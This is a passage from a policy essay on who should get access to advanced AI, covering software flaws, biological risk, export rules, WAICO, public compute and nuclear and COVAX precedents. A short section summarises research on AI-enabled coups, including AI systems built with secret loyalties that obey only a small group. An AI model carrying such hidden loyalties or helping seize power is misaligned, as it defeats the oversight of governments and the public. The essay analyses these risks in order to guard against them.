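| 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

A browser company that works quickly can remove most of the danger during a short head start, but a slow organisation gains little from one. If the organisation in the last row halved its repair time to six months, 63 percent of its flaws would still be open after four months, slightly fewer than the 67 percent if it kept its old speed and had three more months of head start.

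Paying maintainers to check reports and fix flaws may therefore protect people better than delaying a model for another season. But each measure depends on the other. A delay without repairs leaves the same flaws for the next attacker, and publishing a powerful model during the repairs helps attackers find the flaws that remain. Anthropic faces both problems because it can find flaws faster than it can responsibly report them. Garrity counted 18 flaws that someone had fixed before Anthropic told the maintainer.

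Defenders outside the approved group also benefit if they install the updates. Firefox users, for example, gained from Mozilla's access to Mythos. But an outside organisation cannot use Mythos to check software it wrote itself.

### Biology

A software company can send a repair to every computer at almost no cost, but a vaccine needs a factory, trials, and a person to give each dose. Amodei expects sufficiently capable models to help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He expects defence to take years even in the best case, based on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed Covid vaccines at record speed. Zuckerberg answers that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a serious problem. He would control physical materials and speed up cures, and would change course if harmful examples began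 to appear.

Research on how much AI helps people do laboratory work with viruses is mixed. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Jasper Götting and colleagues, posed difficult practical questions about laboratory work, and OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of the expert virologists who took it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested hands-on work instead, by having 153 beginners attempt laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus. Of those with AI help, 5.2 percent completed the core steps, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

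The beginners used models from mid-2025, and much better ones are available now. The study is still useful evidence that a novice can't do the work just by following a chatbot's instructions. It is less informative about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and may lack only the knowledge that the virology test measured.

Zuckerberg's wait-and-adjust policy suits harms that start small, but a pandemic may give no early warning. Suppose a billion people could use a model's full biological ability, and one in a hundred million, or ten people, wanted to release a dangerous virus. If the model gave each of them a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be almost 10 percent. If only 100,000 approved scientists could use this ability, and they were equally unlikely to be malicious, the chance would fall to about one in 100,000.

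These numbers are invented, and an approved user could still misuse the access. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. But restriction does less harm in biology than in hacking, because almost every organisation has software to protect, while relatively few people need help with the riskiest work on viruses. A developer can restrict that help and still let everyone else ask about medicine and ordinary biology.

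Physical safeguards would help however widely developers share their models, because they would still work against someone using a downloaded model. Someone who wants to build a virus from a published sequence usually has to order DNA or buy a machine that makes it. OpenAI supports a California bill, AB 1864, that would require these suppliers to follow federal screening standards. Altman also wants defences that work against any germ, including new ones.

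### Power in a few hands

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that keeping advanced AI with a few is also dangerous. Like Aschenbrenner, they point out that AI soldiers and officials would not refuse orders the way people can.

They describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI that obeys only him. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that an army or government later comes to rely on. Or a small group could keep the best AI for weapons, strategy and hacking to itself and use it to overpower everyone else.

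Wider access directly addresses only the third route, and only if others get models that are about as strong. The public could download last year's model and still be helpless against someone with next year's. Zuckerberg comes close to conceding this when he writes that a self-improving AI might get 100 times more intelligence from the same electricity. At that ratio, a company running it on 1 percent of the world's compute would match everybody else combined.

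He argues that companies like Meta should build enough compute to let people direct most of it while the companies' AI uses the rest to improve itself. He says the most dangerous scenario is a lab training powerful models and keeping them for itself. But outsiders could not easily check whether a company was keeping a promise to let the public direct most of its compute, and Meta would still decide how to use its own share.

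Davidson and colleagues recommend letting several institutions use and examine the strongest systems, auditing models for hidden loyalties, and training AI to refuse to help with a coup. Legislatures, courts, auditors and rival companies would need this access, which means thousands of people rather than billions. They could use a model on the developer's computers without its weights being published. This access would check a company's leaders better than giving every citizen a weaker chatbot, but it would work only if the auditors could refuse approval and the company could not replace them.

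Concentration also has one safety advantage, which is that a handful of companies can agree to slow down more easily than fifty can. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's mathematical model of a race, more competitors meant more danger. Hassabis's standards body would rely on companies being able to agree. But companies that can jointly decide when progress stops can also use that power against new competitors, so the body would need independent members whom the companies do not choose.

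Governments can also misuse the power to restrict access, especially if they keep their criteria secret, as American officials did with Mythos 5 in June. Amodei's agency would have similar power over every strong model. The written reasons and right of appeal that De Mooy wants for model reviews would make abuse by the agency less likely.

### Build defences or limit the spread?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose policies that aim to keep advanced AI from spreading. They argue that such policies are hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to train models is widespread and costs keep falling. They also argue that these policies would leave society dependent on a few providers, whose failures would then affect everyone. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and favor building resilience, meaning society's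 ability to withstand and recover from harm.

They think most protection belongs outside the model. An AI asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the sender is a salesman or a fraudster, but an email filter or a bank can catch the fraud later. The Hugging Face case supports this view, since the safeguards had the same difficulty telling an investigator from an attacker. Altman and Pachocki also use the word "resilience" and compare it to the seat belts, driving licences and crash tests that made cars safer.

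The best reply is that AI is developing over years, whereas the OpenAI Foundation observes that people took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades with electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that society adopts AI much more slowly than companies improve it. But slow adoption is also a problem for resilience. If hospitals and water companies take ten years to adopt new tools, they will also take ten years to adopt new defences, while a criminal can start using a downloaded model next week without anyone's approval.

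Supporters of limiting the spread point out that a developer can publish a model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are published. This favours waiting when the harm could be enormous.

The strongest argument against limiting access to advanced AI is that limits don't contain it. An American company can withhold its model, but a Chinese company may publish a similar one six months later. Delay also causes harm, for example when a company cannot analyse an attack because its AI refuses to help. So limits make sense mainly where a delay of a few months is useful, or where very few suppliers have the ability and none plans to publish it.

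Sorting abilities by how quickly defenders can respond, and by how many people need them, gives different answers for each:

| Ability | Defence | Legitimate users | Access that seems safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, translation, ordinary programming | Existing laws and filters | Almost everyone | Open to all |
| Finding software flaws | Owners repair them | Anyone who runs software | Open to all, after a short head start for makers of shared software |
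| Carrying out whole attacks | Slow and uneven | Security teams | Vetted, for as long as rivals have not published the same ability |
| Making viruses more dangerous | Takes months or years | A few specialist laboratories | Vetted, with no release of weights |
| Automating AI research | Unknown | AI developers, safety researchers | Developers, under outside inspection |

The last row differs from the others because spreading the ability might only add competitors to a dangerous race, while restricting it leaves a few companies with a growing advantage. Neither choice solves the problem unless someone outside the companies can see what they are doing.

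A developer cannot easily apply a different rule to each row, because a single model has many of these abilities. Anthropic can serve Fable 5.2 to the public and filter out requests about viruses, but Moonshot could not publish K3's programming skill without its hacking skill, because the weights contain both. An open-weight developer therefore has to decide whether to release the whole model based on its most dangerous ability. Amodei points to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules, which might make open-weight models safer. If developers could remove a dangerous skill so thoroughly that nobody could cheaply restore it, they could publish the rest of the model.

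## What would a guarantee of equal access require?

Even if governments agreed on which AI abilities were safe for everyone, most people could still suddenly lose access to them, because no company or government has a duty to provide them. Washington, Beijing, the United Nations and OpenAI's chief executive have all proposed ways to spread AI more widely, but none of them guarantees access. A guaranteed minimum looks attainable for abilities that are not dangerous. Equal access would be much harder, because it would mean limiting what rich users can buy as well as helping poor ones.

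### What makes a promise a guarantee

A guarantee is a promise that gives people a claim if it isn't kept. For example, a federal agency insures American bank deposits up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. Banks pay into the insurance fund, and if one fails, the agency usually pays its depositors within days. Altman and Pachocki's June promise of a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth gives nobody such a claim.

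A guarantee of access to AI would have to meet five conditions:

- **Form of access.** The guarantee has to say which form it covers, from hosted use to a say in the rules, and how capable the AI must be.
- **A bound party.** A particular government, company or institution has a duty to provide it.
- **A remedy.** Users who lose access can get compensation, an appeal or another supplier.
- **Money.** Someone has committed enough to pay for it.
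- **Ability to use it.** People have electricity, an internet connection, some training, and a model that works well in their language.

A scheme could meet all five requirements without making access equal, just as deposit insurance protects savings without making everyone's savings the same size. Equal access would also require the amount each person receives to keep up with what the best-supplied users have.

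### Public compute and a share for everyone

Governments come closest to meeting these conditions within their own borders. In January 2023 an American task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers computing power, data and training. The National Science Foundation began a pilot a year later. The full version would average about $433 million a year, roughly what Microsoft spent on AI infrastructure every two days in 2025.

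Britain's public supercomputer Isambard-AI, which opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips roughly comparable to the H100. OpenAI was using about 160 times as many for research at the end of 2025. India's government subsidises the rent on about 38,000 chips, so start-ups and researchers can use them for less than a dollar an hour.

Each of these programmes has a responsible agency and a budget. But researchers have to apply, officials can turn them down, and the next government can cut the funding. The programmes reach almost no one except researchers and company founders.

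In a podcast interview in May 2024, Altman wondered whether the future might hold a "universal basic compute" instead of a universal basic income. Each person would get a share of the computing power behind a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research.

The cost depends almost entirely on the amount, which he did not name. The table uses three possible allotments. A long programming job costs about $10 on Claude Fable 5.2 and about $4 on Kimi K3. The Rori tutoring service costs about $5 per student, which the table counts as a yearly cost.

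| Yearly allotment per person | Cost for all 8.2 billion people | Cost for the 800 million poorest |
|---|---|---|
| 12 programming jobs on Fable 5.2 | $984 billion | $96 billion |
| 12 programming jobs on Kimi K3 | $394 billion | $38 billion |
| Tutoring by text message | $41 billion | $4 billion |

Giving everyone one job a month on the best model would cost more than four times the roughly $212 billion that rich countries gave in development aid in 2024. A government that bought in bulk would probably pay less than list price, but that much extra demand could push up the price of chips.

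A fixed allotment of chips would soon become a much smaller share of the world's AI compute, which has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, an allotment that starts at 1 percent of the total would be 0.4 percent a year later and 0.06 percent after three years. Under Altman's resale option, poor people would have good reason to sell their slices to companies. That would make them better off but leave compute distributed as it is now, so his idea is closer to a basic income than to equal access.

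### What Washington offers other countries

Governments can share AI with one another in three main ways, according to a 2025 paper on international benefit-sharing by Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues. They can share the resources needed to build it, access to finished systems, or the money it earns. The United States mostly sells resources and finished systems.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies to offer complete American AI packages abroad. The department received 78 applications, and companies such as Microsoft and IBM lead the chosen groups, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Each package includes hardware, data tools, models, security and industry-specific applications. IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* reported that the government will market the packages, process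 the groups' export licences first and help them find federal financing.

All of this support goes to sellers. A foreign hospital that buys a package gets whatever its contract provides, and the programme doesn't oblige Washington to keep allowing the exports. The programme may not create many new customers either. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, published in June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urged the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft and not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

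The same department was also making exports harder with its November chip rule, which requires licences to ship advanced chips to Brazil and four Asian countries. One part of the department could therefore be promoting exports to a Brazilian buyer while another was deciding whether to license them.

The State Department launched Pax Silica, the other main American scheme, in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to factories. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) reports that it had 24 members by June. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration in San Francisco. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* reported that they called protecting these supply chains a "shared endeavour" and planned five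 working groups. The partners will also draw up a joint list of technologies to protect, according to Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China*.

The signatories did not promise one another access to AI. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* notes that the declaration is not binding, provides no funds, and guarantees Europe no share of chips, data centres or models. European governments might end up enforcing restrictions on trade with China without an equivalent assurance of their own access. They would still gain earlier warning of shortages, which has some value, but a country warned of a shortage could still be among the last to be supplied.

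### What Beijing offers

China presents its offer as a matter of fairness. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) warned a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 against "creating new historical injustice in AI". He offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groups, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. If 130 countries shared the training places equally, each would get about eight a year. The weather system is the most definite offer, because Xi named the tool and the number of countries, but it is far from a frontier model.

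The day before the speech, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its aims include making AI "available to all" and promoting access to AI technologies and services, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. Members would match suppliers with buyers, share research and help build an open-source ecosystem. Promoting access is a much weaker duty than providing it, and no member has to give another a model or a chip.

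WAICO's members will pay annual contributions, and companies and individuals may also donate, but the amounts are still unknown. A member can leave with a year's notice. That is more notice than Anthropic's foreign customers got in June 2026, but it protects only membership in WAICO, not access to advanced AI.

That seat might be useful because members can shape common standards, by consensus or, failing that, a two-thirds vote, so small countries would have a say that they lack at an American company. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum, so if all 38 countries that had signed by November joined, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 votes could carry a decision. But no member of the G7 or the European Union was among the original signatories, according to The Business Times' *Waico*, and none of the leading American developers would have to follow WAICO's rules.

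The treaty takes effect once three countries have ratified it. Magliveras warned that an organisation with so few members would defeat its own purpose. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November that China was the first to ratify, and the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported that Russia's government accepted the treaty on 18 November. It is unclear whether WAICO legally exists yet, because the Russian business site Klerk.ru gave 26 November as both the date the treaty takes effect and the date of Russia's own decree.

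In September Xi also proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for BRICS, a group of large developing economies that includes China, India, Russia and Brazil. The other members adopted neither idea in their New Delhi Declaration, according to The Indian Express' *China wants to create a BRICS open-source AI ecosystem*. China could raise them again when it chairs the group in 2027.

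### China's draft export rules

A month after Xi's proposal, the Chinese government moved towards controlling the models he had offered to share. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export control list, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The change would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26.

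A developer would need a licence to export a large model's core technology, including its weights, if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the global top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by 20 October, but four had passed 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3. Z.AI's delayed GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters according to The Business Times, would also pass the parameter threshold.

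The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal summed up the draft in the title of its analysis: one AI model, four ways of going abroad, four outcomes. The main cases are these:

| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Serves foreign users through a website, app or API | No licence |
| Leaves already published weights online | No licence |
| Publishes new weights above a threshold | Licence, possibly automatic |
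| Runs such a model on its own servers abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Licenses such weights to a foreign company | Licence |
| Exports a model trained on "core data", the most sensitive official category | Ban |

The draft leaves hosted access unrestricted but puts new copies of the weights, which give more lasting access, under government control. Most new open releases might pass easily, since officials plan to license open-source exports automatically. But the ministry could stop doing so, and someone in Kenya who planned to rely on the next Kimi model would have no right to object.

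The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that it wants to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. The ban on tools for such attacks has much the same rationale as Anthropic's limits on Mythos. The rules were still a draft when Akin described them on 20 November, but companies already had to register exports of the listed technologies. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had finished registering by 22 October.

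Some developers are already being more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship without its weights. Alibaba had also kept its largest 2025 model closed, so the draft may not be the reason it withheld the weights.

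### The United Nations and the question of money

In 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI to "put a floor under the AI divide". In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set a target of $3 billion for the fund, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. That is about 45 cents per person in those countries. If the fund spent everything on Nvidia's newest chips at $60,000 each, it could buy 50,000. Even if each chip matched five H100s, together they would provide a seventh of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

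Three billion dollars could still pay for a lot of tutoring by text message, but donors would decide each year whether to give, and the UN cannot make them. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in July 2026, and Magliveras sees no prospect of binding rules from it.

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a source of money that would grow with the technology. Under their "windfall clause", AI companies would commit now to giving away part of any extremely large future profits. A company gives up little by signing while such profits look unlikely, but the commitment would pay nothing until they arrived. If the trigger were annual profits equal to 1 percent of world output, about $1.2 trillion, no company would yet be close to it. A company that reached it might also be powerful enough to ignore the contract.

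### Building a model of one's own

A country that doesn't trust anyone's promise can try to build its own models, an approach governments call sovereign AI. India belongs to both BRICS and Pax Silica, and is also spending public money on computing power and Indian foundation models. Switzerland's public universities released Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters, in 2025. Its developers published the training data and methods so other countries can learn from the process. But Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters as the largest Apertus model.

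A country with its own model no longer risks a foreign company cutting off its access, but it still depends on chips, which most countries buy from American companies and may need an American licence to import. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026) describes the same problem in Europe, which lacks enough chips, infrastructure and models of its own. For most poor countries, adapting an open-weight model is still cheaper than building a national one.

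| Scheme | Form of access named | Bound party | Remedy | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public research compute | Yes, for approved projects | A national agency | Usually none | Annual budgets |
| Universal basic compute | A slice of unspecified size | None | None | None |
| American exports programme | Packages for sale | The seller, under its contract | Contract law | Buyers, with federal help |
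| Pax Silica | No | None | None | None |
| WAICO | No | None | None | Contributions of unknown size |
| UN fund | Skills, data and compute | None | None | Target of $3 billion |
| National models | Yes | The country's own government | Courts or voters | National budgets |

### The nuclear bargain

The closest precedent for offering a powerful technology in return for restraint is nuclear energy. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to spread peaceful nuclear technology. According to *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026), the speech also served American interests by making the United States look like the responsible superpower and pushing the Soviet Union into an expensive competition to build reactors abroad.

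The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turned the offer into a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return they kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all members agreed to help with "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and know-how. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament.

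Nuclear restraint worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Access to civilian nuclear technology has been less even. Only about thirty countries run nuclear power plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps poorer members with uses such as cancer treatment and crop breeding, but it relies largely on voluntary contributions to fund this work. If a supplier refuses to sell a reactor, the buyer has nowhere to appeal.

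Suppliers also changed the terms of access to nuclear technology. Canada had given India a research reactor for peaceful use, and India used plutonium from it in a nuclear test in 1974. In response, the main suppliers formed a group to restrict exports. In 2008 that group made an exception for India, which had never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, mainly because the United States wanted one. Countries that had signed the treaty and complied with it could fairly ask what they had gained.

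A similar deal on AI would be harder to police. Most power plants run on uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while weapons typically need about 90 percent, and an inspector can measure the difference. A model that writes hospital software may also write cyberattacks, and there is no comparable measurement. The Biological Weapons Convention has the same difficulty. Its members have a right to share in peaceful biology, but it has no inspectorate to check for weapons and no large agency to deliver the benefits.

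One small part of the nuclear system comes close to guaranteeing access. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to fuel a large reactor. A member that meets its safeguards obligations can buy from this bank if its normal supply fails and it can't get fuel on the market. Donors, including the investor Warren Buffett, funded the bank in advance with about $150 million.

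An AI version might hold chips in a neutral country and copies of models in escrow, to be released if a supplier cut off users who had broken no rules. Businesses already use software escrow to protect themselves if a supplier goes bankrupt. But models become outdated much faster than uranium, so the developer would have to keep depositing new ones. It would also have to trust the bank's guards with its most valuable property.

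### COVAX

COVAX was an emergency attempt to guarantee countries a minimum supply of Covid vaccines. The World Health Organization (WHO) and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, set it up in 2020. Rich and poor countries would get vaccines through one pool, in proportion to their populations, until each had enough for 20 percent of its people. Donors would pay for the doses of 92 poorer countries.

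COVAX planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but didn't reach its first billion until mid-January 2022. Rich countries had signed their own contracts with manufacturers, often before COVAX had the money to order, so their orders came ahead of COVAX's. COVAX had also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer. In March 2021, as infections surged at home, India stopped most vaccine exports, and COVAX got no more doses from there until November.

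Rich countries then offered their spare doses. The G7 promised 870 million in June 2021, but many donated doses arrived close to their expiry date. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mainly for that reason, according to UNICEF. Other countries lacked the refrigerators or staff to use the doses they had.

COVAX still delivered nearly 2 billion doses before it closed at the end of 2023, and Gavi estimates that it prevented 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries. By then 57 percent of people in the 92 countries had received two doses, compared with 67 percent worldwide. But many of the doses arrived after the period when they would have saved the most lives.

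COVAX specified what people would get and eventually raised the money, but no manufacturer had to fill its orders first, and no government had to let doses leave the country. In the Pandemic Agreement of May 2025, WHO members tried to fix this before the next emergency. Participating manufacturers would reserve about a fifth of their pandemic vaccine production for the WHO and donate at least half of that share. The members left the terms, and therefore how firm the commitment is, to a later annex.

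AI companies could make a similar commitment by reserving a fixed share of their computing power. A share would grow with capacity, unlike a promised number of chips. Promising a share before a shortage is also easier than handing over chips during one.

### Would a country in a race keep its word?

A government keeps a promise to share AI as long as breaking it would do the government more harm than good. In a normal year the promise is easy to keep, since exports bring in money and goodwill. In a war, a chip shortage or a sudden technical breakthrough, the gain from keeping AI at home can become much larger, and recipients would lose access when they needed it most. If there were a 5 percent chance of such a crisis each year, access would have about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years.

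The promise is even weaker for a rival. Aschenbrenner and Amodei have both suggested that the United States could win first and share the benefits afterwards. But if winning brings a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could punish the winner for breaking its word. A more convincing argument for racing therefore gives China less reason to believe an offer to share later. Chang Jun Yan, a scholar in Singapore, thinks a US-China agreement on slowing down is almost impossible because AI has become central to national security, according to a BBC report relayed by 24tv.ua. An agreement to share frontier models would require even more of both governments.

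Allies can't be sure of keeping their access either. Britain and the United States agreed in 1943 to work together on the atomic bomb, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill privately promised to continue after the war. In 1946 Congress, many of whose members did not know about the promise, barred sharing nuclear secrets with any country, including Britain. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and the two countries resumed full cooperation in 1958, after Britain had shown that it could build the bomb without American help. This is a strong example for supporters of sovereign AI, though few countries could afford to follow it.

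*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states make their promises more credible by building AI agents that refuse orders that would breach a particular treaty. If such agents ran a shared data centre, they might refuse an order to cut off a partner's access. But the government that owned the building could still replace the agents or switch off the power, and nobody has yet shown how a foreign inspector could verify what an agent would do.

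A promise of access is more believable when the provider cannot take back what it has given. Published model weights cannot be taken back, and neither can chips in the recipient's own data centre, though chips wear out and both fall behind the frontier. Competition between suppliers also helps, as it did when Washington and Moscow both offered nuclear reactors. A country that can buy from both American and Chinese companies has some protection against being cut off by either, unless a crisis between the United States and China makes both cut exports at once.

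### A minimum instead of equality

Equal access would require far more than guaranteeing everyone a generous minimum. Even if everyone had the same model, someone would have to stop companies and rich people from buying extra compute, or raise everyone's allotment each time they did. Governments racing to lead in AI would have to accept the same limit for their own armies. None of the proposals from Washington, Beijing, the UN or Altman includes any of these measures.

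Guaranteeing a minimum level of access would require much less of the leaders than guaranteeing equal access, because they could keep their lead. The minimum could be a hosted assistant no more than a year behind the best public model, without abilities that defenders can't yet handle. Several companies in different countries could run it under contract, with penalties for cutting people off and a prepaid reserve to keep the service running. At least at first, the yearly cost could be closer to the table's figure for tutoring than to its figures for programming. Much of the money would have to go to internet connections and training, since about 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025.

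If the guaranteed minimum is defined by a fixed delay, people who rely on it could fall further behind when AI progress speeds up, even if no one breaks the agreement. Staged releases of new models have the same problem. A minimum also would not give the people who rely on it any power over the companies and governments with much stronger AI.

Middle powers could start to guarantee equal access without the United States or China taking part. They could pool money, install chips at home and run open-weight models for one another's citizens, with a court that all of them accept. They would still need American licences for many of the chips and, at present, would depend on Chinese companies being willing and allowed to publish new models.
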